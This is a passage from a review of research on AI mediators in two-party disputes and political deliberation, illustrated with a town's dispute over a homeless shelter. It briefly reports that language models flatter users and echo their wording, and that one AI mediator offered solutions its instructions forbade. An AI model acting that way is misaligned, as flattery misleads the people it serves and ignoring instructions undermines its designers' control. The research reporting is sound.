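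All 22 pairs who read the complex text wrote a joint statement, compared with 10 of the 22 pairs who read the simple one. Their statements were also better reasoned, averaging 3.59 out of 5 against 2.10. Participants wrote down their own thoughts afterwards, and trained coders rated these from 1 to 7 for *integrative complexity*, which means recognizing several legitimate perspectives and working out how they relate. The average rating was 4.20 after the complex text and 2.47 after the simple one.

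The complex text also changed the conversations. People who had read it spent roughly 15 seconds asking about the other person's view for every 100 seconds they spent stating their own, compared with about four seconds for those who had read the simple text (converted from the logarithms that Kugler and Coleman report). Readers of the complex text remembered the discussion as somewhat more pleasant.

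This is a large difference for a few minutes' reading, but there are reasons to discount it. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so part of the difference could come from the one-sided text making discussions worse. The researchers also told one group that considering different perspectives is important and the other that having a clear perspective is, so people may have behaved as they thought the researchers wanted. The pairs were strangers, and nothing depended on their anonymous statements about euthanasia, so agreeing was easier than it would be in a dispute over where forty people will sleep.

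Still, a mediator could easily adapt the method. Before the next meeting in the town, both sides could read the same page, which might include this passage:

"The town has duties to people who sleep outside and to children who walk to school. Does it fail the people sleeping outside if it takes another month to consult parents? Does it fail the children if it opens the shelter before anyone has checked their route? Would it fail both groups if the shelter opened with too few staff?"

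Interest reframing would turn the same dispute into a list of things to trade, while this version keeps the moral language and treats both duties as real. It should therefore suit a value conflict in which each side sees only one of the duties, but not a dispute about whether someone lied. If the minutes show that the council chose the site before it consulted anyone, a page of balanced questions about the nature of consultation would only obscure that fact.

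### Disagreeing without trying to agree

The complexity experiment still measured success by whether people could agree on a statement. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues designed the CONSIDER prototype on the view that agreement is often the wrong goal in a radical moral disagreement, and that people can gain from arguing even when no one changes sides.

Their case comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Mill gave three reasons to take an opposing view seriously. It may be true. It may be wrong overall but contain a part of the truth that one's own view lacks. And even if it is entirely wrong, arguing with it helps people understand why they believe what they do. Mill thought an unchallenged belief becomes a "dead dogma" that people hold out of habit. None of these reasons depends on the two sides moving closer to agreement.

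CONSIDER leads one user through five stages, with different AI agents doing the work at different points:

1. The user chooses from a set of divisive subjects, such as immigration or war, and narrows it to something concrete, because abstract questions may not feel like real disagreements.
2. An agent asks what the user believes, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user can correct.
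3. A second agent uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, including the opponent's core values, the commitments they would never give up and their main reason for rejecting the user's view.
4. A third agent argues from that profile. It also asks questions and tries to find out whether the disagreement is about facts or about which values should come first.
5. Other models analyse the conversation. They show the user where the two sides agreed and disagreed, which values came up most, and how far the user admitted uncertainty.

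The third stage comes before the argument because language models tend to flatter users and copy their wording. If the model invented the opponent during the conversation, the opponent might just reverse whatever the user had last said. A fixed profile gives the user a steadier position to argue against.

There is no evidence yet on whether any of this works. Sixteen experts who tried the prototype at a seminar in February 2026 identified several risks. Users might treat the conversation as a contest to win, or come away more entrenched. They might adopt the system's summary of their beliefs in place of their own words, or come to prefer arguing with a machine to the harder work of talking to their neighbours. The models might also draw their "opposing" views from a narrow range of moral outlooks. The prototype can't look up evidence, so it may fail to challenge a user who repeats a false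 claim.

In the British study, discussion improved feelings less when partners disagreed, which gives some reason to doubt that structured argument will make people like each other. But Hohnen-Ford and colleagues aim for clearer thinking about values, so a fair test would measure whether users could afterwards explain both their own position and the opposing one better, and whether they became more willing to discuss the subject with others.

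In the town, a tool like this could help the opponents who reject any shelter without compulsory treatment, since no trade or new norm is likely to satisfy them. One of them could practise answering someone who thinks shelter should never depend on good behaviour, without the risk of a neighbour calling her heartless. She might then explain her objection more clearly at the meeting, or better understand why the supporters find it so offensive. The council would still have to decide whether to open the warehouse, and she might still vote against every councillor who supported it.

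## What AI mediators do in disputes between two parties

A mediator can help the parties trade interests, seek new norms or explore the moral question, but the AI mediators tested so far mostly look for a deal. Hale and Gratch's experiment provides the best evidence because its AI mediator took part while people were still arguing. In most other studies, language models commented on finished conversations or played the disputants as well as the mediator.

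### An argument over a basketball jersey

Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people online to play the seller in the jersey dispute. In the story, a buyer orders the jersey for a sick nephew, believes the seller sent the wrong one and wants a refund. The seller believes the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies.

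The language model GPT-4o played every buyer, and the researchers told the sellers only afterwards. The researchers wanted angry buyers because talks in this dispute usually fail when a seller answers anger with anger, and they used a model because many human buyers stay calm. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator from the same recruitment website, and the rest had none. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away. If either side walked away, the seller lost a bonus of up to $3.

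| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Disputes that ended without a deal | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | – |
| Opportunities to speak at which the mediator suggested a trade | 38% | 7% | – |

Fewer disputes collapsed with the AI mediator, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). About half of all disputes failed, compared with roughly one in five when two people act out the same story without a mediator.

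The AI had a clearer effect on tone. Another language model rated the emotions in each message from 0 to 1. Anger, fear and sadness together averaged 0.24 in the sellers' messages just before the AI spoke and 0.18 just after. This average did not fall significantly after human mediators spoke. The researchers also had the AI mark where it would have stepped in during disputes without a mediator, and they found no significant fall at those points, so the sellers weren't simply calming down by themselves.

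The model's emotion ratings are rough, however. When people rated a sample of the same messages, their ratings correlated moderately with the model's for anger (0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). For anger alone, the difference between the three conditions fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Joy and compassion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after the AI's messages, but the conditions did not clearly differ there either.

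One failed mediation, led by a human, shows why better offers may not be enough. The mediator suggested a refund in exchange for the jersey, and both sides accepted the idea, but they could not agree about who had behaved badly. The seller wanted an apology for a review he or she considered dishonest, and the buyer refused to apologize unless the seller admitted a mistake. The seller wrote, "I don't negotiate with customers like this," and the talks ended.

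### Measuring the room for a trade

Hale and Gratch also tested whether an AI mediator helps more when the two sides have different priorities. Each seller divided 100 points among the issues. The buyer's points were fixed, with 57 on the refund. From these numbers the researchers calculated each dispute's *integrative potential*, a measure of how much the two sides could gain by trading:

integrative potential = 1 − (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

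A and B are the two sides' lists of points. A · B is the two sides' points on each issue multiplied together, then added up across all the issues. |A| is the square root of the sum of A's squared points, and |B| is the same for B. The fraction is called the *cosine similarity* of the two lists. Integrative potential is 0 when the two sides' priorities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

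In the shelter dispute, the supporters gave 55 points to beds, 10 to distance, 10 to security and 25 to board seats. The opponents gave 15 points to beds, 50 to distance, 25 to security and 10 to board seats.

- A · B = 825 + 500 + 250 + 250 = 1,825
- |A| = 62.0 and |B| = 58.7
- integrative potential = 1 − 1,825 / (62.0 × 58.7), or about 0.50

By comparison, the integrative potential between the buyer and a jersey seller with exactly average priorities would have been only about 0.08, because both cared most about the refund.

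The more integrative potential a dispute had, the better the AI did relative to the human mediators. This pattern was statistically significant for the sellers' points (p = 0.04) but not for the buyers' (p = 0.16), and it narrowly missed significance for the joint total (p = 0.056). Hale and Gratch think the AI's suggested trades may explain the pattern, but they did not test this.

The formula gives a strange result for the opponents who reject any shelter and put all 100 points on whether one opens. If the supporters leave their points on the other four issues, the two lists don't overlap, and the integrative potential is 1, the highest possible score, even though no trade can satisfy both sides. If the supporters moved half their points to that issue, the score would drop to 0.15, although neither side would be any less willing to deal.

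Points also imply that enough gains on other issues can make up for any loss, which someone with a sacred value denies. A homeowner who cares only about the price of her house and a neighbour who thinks it is wrong to house people without requiring treatment might both put all 100 points on stopping the shelter. Their identical points would not show that the homeowner might accept compensation while the neighbour might find the offer insulting.

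The scoring of failed talks has a similar problem. Hale and Gratch gave both sides zero points when anyone walked away. A seller who would rather lose $3 than reward a customer she thinks dishonest gets what she wants by walking away, but she scores the same as someone who conceded everything. Priorities can also shift during a quarrel. When the researchers asked people for their priorities again afterwards, the new answers correlated only moderately with the old ones (0.58).

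### Why the AI proposed so many trades

Hale and Gratch suggest that language models may naturally lean towards *evaluative mediation*, in which the mediator proposes solutions as well as helping people communicate. In one typical message, the AI restated what each side wanted and then offered two complete packages, one in which the buyer kept the jersey and one in which they returned it. The human mediators made vaguer suggestions. For example, one mediator told the parties they would both have to compromise.

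Besides proposing deals, the AI asked more questions than the humans did about what people wanted and why, and showed more signs of active listening. The researchers sorted messages by purpose and found that the AI's messages served about three purposes each, compared with one for the humans'.

The instructions probably encouraged this style. They listed five reasons to step in: escalating hostility, deadlock, misunderstanding, unreasonable demands and a request for help. They did not list an accusation that deserved an answer. The mediators also had to look for deals that benefited both sides, and a mediator who can see that the buyer has put 57 points on the refund and that the seller cares more about a review has an obvious trade to suggest.

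But the human mediators worked from the same instructions and points. They also had a financial reason to find trades, since part of their bonus depended on how much of the available joint gain the parties achieved. So the instructions and points can't by themselves explain why the AI suggested so many more trades than the humans did. They may still explain why it suggested trades at all, if the AI followed them more diligently than people earning a few dollars. Researchers could test this by hiding the points or removing the request for mutually beneficial deals, then counting the AI's suggestions again.

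Other studies show that instructions can change an AI mediator's style. Bergen and Kraus compared their preparation tool with professional mediators, who each talked privately with one student about the roommate dispute. In the tool's first version, 36.6% of the AI's messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 18.9% of the professionals'. Students who talked to the AI afterwards rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who talked to a professional rated them as less important. After the researchers told the AI to affirm less and challenge vague answers, and had a second model reject messages that only praised the user, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%.

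AI mediators don't always follow their instructions, though. Bergen and Kraus had told the AI not to offer solutions, but when a user in their sample conversation didn't want to dust or vacuum, it suggested a small trade, pairing that refusal with a chore the user was willing to do. The idea may have come from the same instructions, which included a stage on priorities and trade-offs.

Designers can also ask for a different kind of mediation. *ProMediate* (2025), a test of AI mediators in simulated negotiations, put descriptions of four styles into the mediator's instructions, including facilitative and transformative mediation, neither of which relies on the mediator to propose a deal. An AI mediator's tendency to favor trades is therefore best understood as a response to being given a list of issues and asked to help the parties settle. An AI told to explore the accusation first might behave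 quite differently.

### Choosing when to step in, and what to say

Before the live experiment, the same research group had tested whether language models recognise a dispute that needs help. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, reports two studies that used the jersey story with people on both sides. The paper extended the group's *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (2025).

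In the first study, GPT-4 read recorded disputes one exchange at a time and rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10, without knowing how each dispute would end. Its ratings averaged 5.51 in disputes that ended without a deal and 3.16 in those that ended with one. They were also higher when the parties reported more frustration.

The researchers then asked 106 people to compare an intervention by the model with one by an untrained person. The raters didn't know which was which, and 71 of them preferred the model's. But the disputants never saw either message, so the result shows only what looks helpful to an onlooker.

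In the second study, 98 pairs argued with an untrained human mediator present, and the researchers worked out afterwards when a model would have spoken. Disputes failed 29% of the time when the mediator's timing was less like the model's and 11% when it was more alike, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the model's timing, because both the human and the model would stay silent in a calm dispute, and calm disputes tend to settle anyway. Among mediators who did speak, disputes were significantly less likely to fail when the mediator's reasons for intervening matched the model's, though this too is only a correlation.

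Models did much worse in conversations about cultural values. For *CC-Mediation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 1,661 dialogues between people from different countries. In one, Ryan from Cyprus and Mia from Singapore disagree about what makes a good neighbour. Six models each read 158 of the dialogues and had to pick the turn at which a mediator should step in. Their accuracy ranged from 11% to 36%, compared with about 17% for guessing. Most models chose a turn near the beginning, whatever the people were saying. Asking the models to reason step by step made five of the six less accurate.

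These were older or smaller models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a newer one might do better. Training three of the small models on similar dialogues also helped a great deal, and each then picked the right turn more than 91% of the time.

The researchers also gave the models written guidance on how to respond to different attitudes towards cultural difference. In the example, the AI points to a living environment that both neighbours would value, so it reframes the argument around a shared value rather than proposing a trade. With the guidance, four of the six models followed the intended approach more closely and two followed it less closely, according to another model that graded them. Written guidance therefore doesn't guarantee the style a designer wants.

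Lee and colleagues count mediation as successful when it moves one speaker towards accepting the other culture's view as equally valid. This aim is much more ambitious than helping two people talk. In the shelter dispute, a mediator with this aim would try to change what the supporter believes about the town's duty.

### Hostile arguments on Reddit

To study mediation in online flame wars, Li and colleagues collected 737 hostile threads on subjects from gaming to religion. For each thread, three language models proposed standards for a good mediator, which people checked. Twelve models then assessed each argument and wrote a message meant to calm the participants, and another model graded the results out of ten.

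The models' average scores ranged only from 7.81 to 8.41. All twelve models' calming messages scored lowest in threads about religion. The researchers suggest this is because models are more cautious about sensitive subjects and were trained on more discussion of topics such as games.

Li and colleagues estimated how Reddit users would react by having a small language model write their replies. They conclude that mediation made these replies less toxic. But their results table compares the mediators with one another and gives no figures for the original threads, so it doesn't show how large the improvement was. The simulated users were about equally argumentative whichever model mediated.

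Human mediators wrote shorter, more readable messages than the AI, asked more questions and addressed the other person as "you" more often. The AI's messages were more formal and more neutral. The human messages came from a different collection of threads, which limits the comparison.

Avoiding "you" makes a message sound less accusing, but it can make a personal accusation harder to respond to. A statement like "There are understandable concerns on both sides" would offend nobody at the shelter meeting, but it wouldn't show the supporter that the mediator had heard what she said about her opponents' character.

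### SoCRATES and other simulated disputes

To test mediators on many kinds of dispute, researchers often have language models play the parties. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest such test. An AI system searched the web for real public conflicts, and another model turned them into 40 fictional scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that the parties failed to resolve three times in a row without a mediator. They then varied each one in 14 ways, for example by making the parties more emotional or adding a third party.

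Each party had a private list of priorities worth 100 points. Unlike the mediators in the jersey experiment, the mediator never saw these lists and had to infer from the conversation what each party wanted.

The main score, *consensus gain*, measures how much of the remaining disagreement the mediator removes. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, agreement ends at 0.40 without a mediator and at 0.60 with one. The mediator has removed a third of the remaining disagreement, because (0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) is about 0.33.

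The best of the eight models, GPT-5.4-mini, closed 34.4% of the gap on average, and the worst, Qwen3-30B, closed 15.7%. The table shows the results by type of dispute.

| Kind of dispute | Average gap closed by the eight models | Gap closed by the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 41.3% | 55.6% |
| Healthcare | 35.6% | 48.6% |
| Environment | 25.4% | 35.0% |
| Between businesses | 24.5% | 34.6% |
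| Public policy | 22.4% | 36.0% |
| International | 22.2% | 33.8% |
| Legal | 19.0% | 41.2% |
| Within an organisation | 16.6% | 29.5% |

The models did best in disputes over transactions, such as the one about the jersey. A dispute over a homeless shelter is closer to public policy, where the average gain was about half as large. Good results in consumer disputes may therefore be weak evidence of how well an AI mediator would do at a public meeting.

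Of the eight models, the two that intervened most often, after nearly a third of the parties' turns, had the lowest average gains. All eight did worse when both parties were emotionally reactive and when they competed hard for their own interests.

These scores may understate what AI mediators can do now. The two proprietary mediators were small versions, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, although the larger GPT-5.4 was available and wrote the scenarios. The averages also include the harder variations. In the original 40 scenarios, the four best models closed about half the gap.

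A more basic problem in applying the results to moralized disputes is that Yun and colleagues instructed the simulated parties to trade. The instructions were to pursue the topics with the most points, "flex on low-weight ones", and consider the whole deal, not one topic at a time. A person who believes that every lost bed leaves somebody outside has no such instructions and may not be willing to trade.

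In their hospital scenario, an accusation becomes a choice of remedies. A hospital network has cut services before the regulator approved the closure of one of its hospitals, and the parties must decide how to hold it accountable. One option combines a public apology by the chief executive with $5 million in community grants. Another is a compliance plan with no apology. The mediator can help the parties choose, but the score can't show whether anyone meant the apology or thought it enough. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure satisfaction, fairness or restored trust.

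An earlier simulation looked more directly at wrongdoing. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used a language model to play everyone involved in disputes based on 330 real civil cases in China, then rewrote the cases to introduce or emphasise a particular cause. When the cause was misconduct, 36% of the disputes settled, compared with 47% when it was competition for resources and 68% when it was an outside event such as a natural disaster. The researchers mark none of these differences as significant, but the parties in the misconduct cases were the least satisfied.

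This is consistent with the idea that accusations make people harder to reconcile. But language models have learned from human writing about conflict, so they may be reproducing a familiar idea about how people behave.

The same simulation also gives a reason not to judge a mediator by settlements alone. When Chen and colleagues told all the parties to put the other side's interests first, 97% of the disputes settled, up from 82%, but the parties' average satisfaction was 53 out of 100, compared with 55 before.

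### Real grievances and trained mediators

None of these studies put an AI mediator between two people with a real grievance against each other. The Reddit users' anger was real, but they never received the AI's messages. The sellers in the jersey experiment received messages from an AI, but they were playing a role against a machine. Hale and Gratch say researchers still need to test whether the results hold for disputes between two people.

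None of the studies compared an AI with a trained mediator while both parties were present. The human mediators in the jersey disputes were untrained, so the AI's advantage in proposing trades is only over beginners. Bergen and Kraus did use professional mediators, and found that students' trust in the mediator rose by similar amounts with the AI and with a person. But the study had only 38 students and ended before any negotiation, so it can't show whether preparation with an AI or with a person leads to better agreements.

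The studies also didn't measure whether the parties thought each other immoral, or compare an AI that talks about interests with one that responds to the accusation. The jersey experiment could be adapted to do both. Researchers could recruit people for both sides and ask them beforehand how dishonest they think the other person is. Half the pairs would have an AI mediator that proposes trades, and the rest would have one that first asks what each person wants the other to admit.

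## What AI mediators do in political deliberation

AI mediators in two-party disputes mostly look for a deal, such as a refund. People discussing a public policy, like lowering the voting age, often have nothing to trade, so AI systems for political deliberation work on what people say to each other or how they prepare to say it.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. In 2024 Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, reported experiments on it with 5,734 people in the UK. Most took part in groups of about five, and the members of a group never spoke to each other. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the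 process took about 15 minutes:

1. *Opinions.* Each person privately writes a short paragraph, usually giving a position and a reason for it.
2. *Candidate statements.* A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. *Predicted rankings.* A smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts, judging from what that person wrote. The system treats these rankings as votes in an election and keeps the winner.
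4. *Real rankings.* The system repeats the second and third steps to produce several winners, and the participants rank those themselves.
5. *Critiques.* Everyone privately criticises the statement that came top.
6. *Revision.* The system uses the critiques to draft new statements, and the group ranks them. Each person then chooses between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The election compares the drafts in pairs. To see what it could do to an accusation, suppose three supporters and two opponents of the shelter take part, and the model writes three drafts:

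- A: "The town must open the shelter before winter, and the people who object are putting comfort before lives."
- B: "The town should open the shelter before winter, with a warden on the school route."
- C: "The town should not open a shelter near a school."

One supporter prefers A, then B, then C. The other two supporters prefer B, then A, then C. Both opponents prefer C, then B, then A. Draft B beats A by four votes to one and C by three to two, so it wins and the accusation is left out, although one supporter ranked the draft containing it first. If all three supporters had ranked A first, it would have beaten each of the others by three votes to two, and the group's statement would have contained an accusation against two of its own members. The two opponents could then have objected only in their critiques.

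### What the 2024 experiments found

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. These mediators received some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were amateurs, like the human mediators in the jersey experiment. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but not fairer as summaries of the group's opinions or better at including the minority's view.

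Participants' critiques led to statements they liked better. In three samples, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. In another experiment, they ranked revised statements higher when the machine had received their critiques than when it had not.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides usually moves the score by 40 points, so the average gain is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group.

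Participants' views did not converge when they only read each other's opinions, without a mediator. But in an exploratory analysis, views converged about as much when the group preferred a human mediator's statement as when it preferred the AI's. The convergence may therefore come from having a good joint statement, whoever writes it.

The machine also gave minorities some influence over its statements. Tessler and colleagues used a language-processing model to place every opinion and statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement with the policy, then estimated how far the minority's opinions had pulled the statement towards them. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. Participants themselves, however, moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while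 the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

Finally, the researchers recruited 200 people who matched the UK population on characteristics such as age and income, and had them discuss nine subjects over three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change, which the researchers had half expected because the issue is so entrenched. This suggests that AI mediation may be less effective in disputes where people already think the other side is wicked.

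Some of the same researchers discuss open questions in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They warn that a system that seeks endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements. For a discussion among 1,000 residents, they suggest running the process at 100 virtual tables of ten people, then combining the tables' statements ten at a time. They also worry that the predicted rankings could be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. In the town, a supporter could then see that the system had wrongly predicted she would accept a statement without her accusation.

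It is also unclear whether people would take part in good faith if the result mattered. An opponent who wanted ten beds might claim to want none to pull the statement in his direction. The 2024 participants had little reason to do this, because nothing depended on what they wrote.

*Habermolt* (2026), a later system, goes further in removing people from the conversation by delegating their side of the deliberation to AI representatives. It identifies participants' limited time as the remaining bottleneck, since they would otherwise still have to read, write and return as a discussion develops. Delegation may suit a consultation with thousands of residents, but it would suit the shelter's supporter less well, because she would no longer make her accusation herself and an opponent would no longer answer it personally.

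### Whether moral claims become practical ones

No one appears to have measured whether the Habermas Machine turns moral claims into practical ones. Tessler and colleagues placed statements on a line according to which side of a question they took, not the kind of reason they gave, so "The town has a duty to open the shelter" and "The shelter would save money on emergency services" would both fall on the same side.

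The design could favor either practical proposals or vague moral statements. A draft does well if people who disagree are all likely to rank it highly. Opponents may find a warden easier to accept than the supporters' idea of duty, but they might also accept a moral statement as vague as "Everyone in this town deserves to be safe." The experiments provide even less evidence about accusations, because the researchers had screened the questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments.

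The researchers have published their data, so someone could study this without recruiting new participants. The same technique could score each text on a scale from purely moral to purely practical argument. If the group statements were consistently closer to the practical end than the opinions they were based on, the machine would be reframing. A reader could also count how many criticisms of the other side's character carried over from the opinions into the group statements.

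The nearest evidence is how people react to ordinary AI answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers to politically divisive questions and explain what they liked or disliked. Some people who gave very low ratings complained that the AI had applied cost-benefit analysis to a moral problem, which they found dehumanizing. Their reaction resembles the outrage at the hospital director who took a long time to weigh a child's life against money. But only 8% of ratings were very low, and this was one of 22 common complaints, so the study doesn't show how often people object to practical language.

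### Politer messages about guns

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tried to change the tone of political messages without changing their content. They had 1,574 Americans chat online about gun laws, each with someone who disagreed. In some randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant that ran on the language model GPT-3. The assistant occasionally held back a message and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner could legitimately hold a different view, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send one of these, edit it, or keep the original.

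Writers accepted two-thirds of the suggestions. In chats long enough for at least one suggestion, their partners rated the conversation about four percentage points better than people in ordinary chats did, on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. The partners were also about 2.5 points more willing to respect their opponents' views and let them argue for those views, and this difference grew to about six points in the longest chats. The writers showed a similar gain in respect but did not think the conversation had gone better. Neither group's opinions about gun laws changed more than they did in ordinary chats. The researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

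Argyle and colleagues sorted the messages by topic, such as background checks or school safety, to check that the content had stayed the same. The suggestions did not alter the mix of topics. But topic is a loose measure of content. Like the imagined "tone-meter" for separated parents, the assistant may have removed accusations that the writers meant, and a message about school safety would still be classified under that topic without its accusation.

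Later researchers have studied more than tone. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) compares two kinds of AI suggestion, individual and relational, in group chats about US immigration. The individual suggestions helped people express their own views but did little to help them moderate or combine different positions.

Other researchers used AI to add content openly. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which small groups spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot added an argument that nobody had raised. This widened the range of arguments, even when participants knew the bot was an AI. A bot at the shelter meeting could add a point without rewording anything the supporter or the opponents had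 said. For example, it might point out that nobody had asked what the people sleeping outside wanted.

### Thinking before the discussion

An AI system can also help before the discussion and then stay out of it, so it never restates one side's position to the other. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, making work a condition of Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

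Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes talking to an AI. It helped them put their view into words, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how an opponent might reason. The researchers instructed it to stay neutral and not to press anyone to change their mind. Other participants answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. All the groups then discussed their policy by text chat without the AI.

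A language model scored the messages on seven aspects of good deliberation, such as how well people justified their claims and how they treated counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the AI scored higher than groups that had watched the video (*d* = 0.31) and groups that had written alone (*d* = 0.27). About 62% of the AI groups scored above the median video group. The benefit over the video was larger in groups with people on both sides of the policy (*d* = 0.38), and groups without opposing views showed no clear benefit.

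Writing alone did not improve the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did. So the questions were not enough, and people seem to have needed a response to their answers.

Before the discussion, people who had used the AI also reported slightly more empathy for their opponents (*d* = 0.15) and a slightly better understanding of their opponents' reasons (*d* = 0.17) than those who had written alone. Most of the differences in attitude disappeared after the discussion, perhaps because the other participants learned similar things by talking to real opponents. Opinions changed by about the same amount in all three conditions, but earlier with the AI. During preparation, 30% of people who used it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who watched the video.

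These results have some weaknesses. The same language model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so its scores may have favored habits that the reflection had encouraged. Li and colleagues did find that the scores agreed well with those of another model and of people who checked a sample. Everyone in a group had also had the same preparation, which is unlikely at a public meeting, and the participants were anonymous strangers who had not accused each other of anything.

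In the town, the AI might ask the supporter, "What do you know about why they object, and what are you assuming?" She might realise that she has never asked any of the opponents. As with CONSIDER, she would examine her view in private, but she would then meet the people she disagrees with. She would choose whether to soften her accusation, and if she repeated it, the opponents would hear it in her own words.

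### What counts as success

The Habermas Machine experiments measured agreement, the gun-law experiment measured whether people felt heard, and the self-reflection experiment measured the quality of the arguments. A mediator could do well on one of these and badly on the others.

Agreement scores can be misleading because they don't record why people changed sides. A group that goes from three against two to four against one counts as less divided, even if the person who switched was right the first time or just wanted the discussion to end. Movement towards the midpoint is a different measure, since two sides can become less extreme without anyone switching. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues object that people using this measure can mistake weaker conviction for better thinking. Less hostility is valuable, but people can like each other more and still not know how to settle the dispute.

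Another option is to ask whether people changed their minds for good reasons. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes DeliberationBench, which assesses an AI's influence by comparing it with deliberative polling. In deliberative polling, a representative group reads balanced material and discusses it before answering.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a measure he calls *maximum equal approval*. As many people as possible on each side should say that a text fairly includes their view, and the two sides should say so at the same rate. Nobody has to change their mind, agree with the other side, or like the text.

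Stray and colleagues later made this more precise. They first discard any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. From the remaining answers, they choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. The table applies this method to four accounts of the shelter dispute, with invented figures.

| Account of the dispute | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Gap |
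|---|---|---|---|
| Makes only the supporters' case | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Gives both cases, but the supporters' at greater length | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Gives both cases equally fully | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| Says only that the issue is complicated | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

The last account has no gap, but the third is more popular with both sides, so the method discards the last and chooses the third. This prevents an AI mediator from scoring well by saying nothing of substance.

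In the study of 7,434 Americans, balanced answers gave each side a paragraph and ended by acknowledging that the issue involves trade-offs and that reasonable people disagree. On a scale from 0 to 1, their approval averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. Answers that argued only for the reader's own side scored slightly higher, at 0.74 and 0.75. The balanced answer achieved maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues.

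Winning approval for balanced answers can be harder on moral issues. Conservatives' approval on abortion was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. People also approved less of AI answers to emotionally or politically charged questions, the kind that come up in an angry meeting. Some participants rejected balance itself. One wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Stray and colleagues' main results also measure whether people approved of an answer rather than whether it included their view fairly, although ratings on the two were closely related.

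One clear advantage of equal approval in a moralized dispute is that the text can include an accusation. A mediator could write, "Some supporters believe the opponents are putting comfort before lives. The opponents say they are afraid for their children." Both sides could call that an accurate account. The opponents could never endorse the accusation as their own view, so a system that seeks a statement everyone agrees with has a reason to leave it out.

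Peacebuilders have a similar aim, according to Lena Slachmuijlder of the Kroc Institute's contributors. They seek enough mutual recognition for people to stay in a relationship despite disagreeing. Stray stresses that his measure treats people as equals without assuming that their views are equally good. But he accepts that treating two sides alike can be unjust when one has much more power, and that someone has to decide which groups count as sides. The people who would sleep in the shelter, for example, might not be surveyed. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Position* that true political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that AI systems can only approximate it.

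### Agreement that people reach and agreement that a machine produces

Critics of the Habermas Machine argue that it can produce a statement people will sign without helping them reach agreement. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, asks in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* whether participants come to understand and respect their opponents, or whether the AI just finds "a linguistic compromise without addressing the underlying tensions". He points out that the 2024 researchers did not measure how participants' attitudes to each other changed. He thinks much of the value of deliberation comes from the friction that the machine removes.

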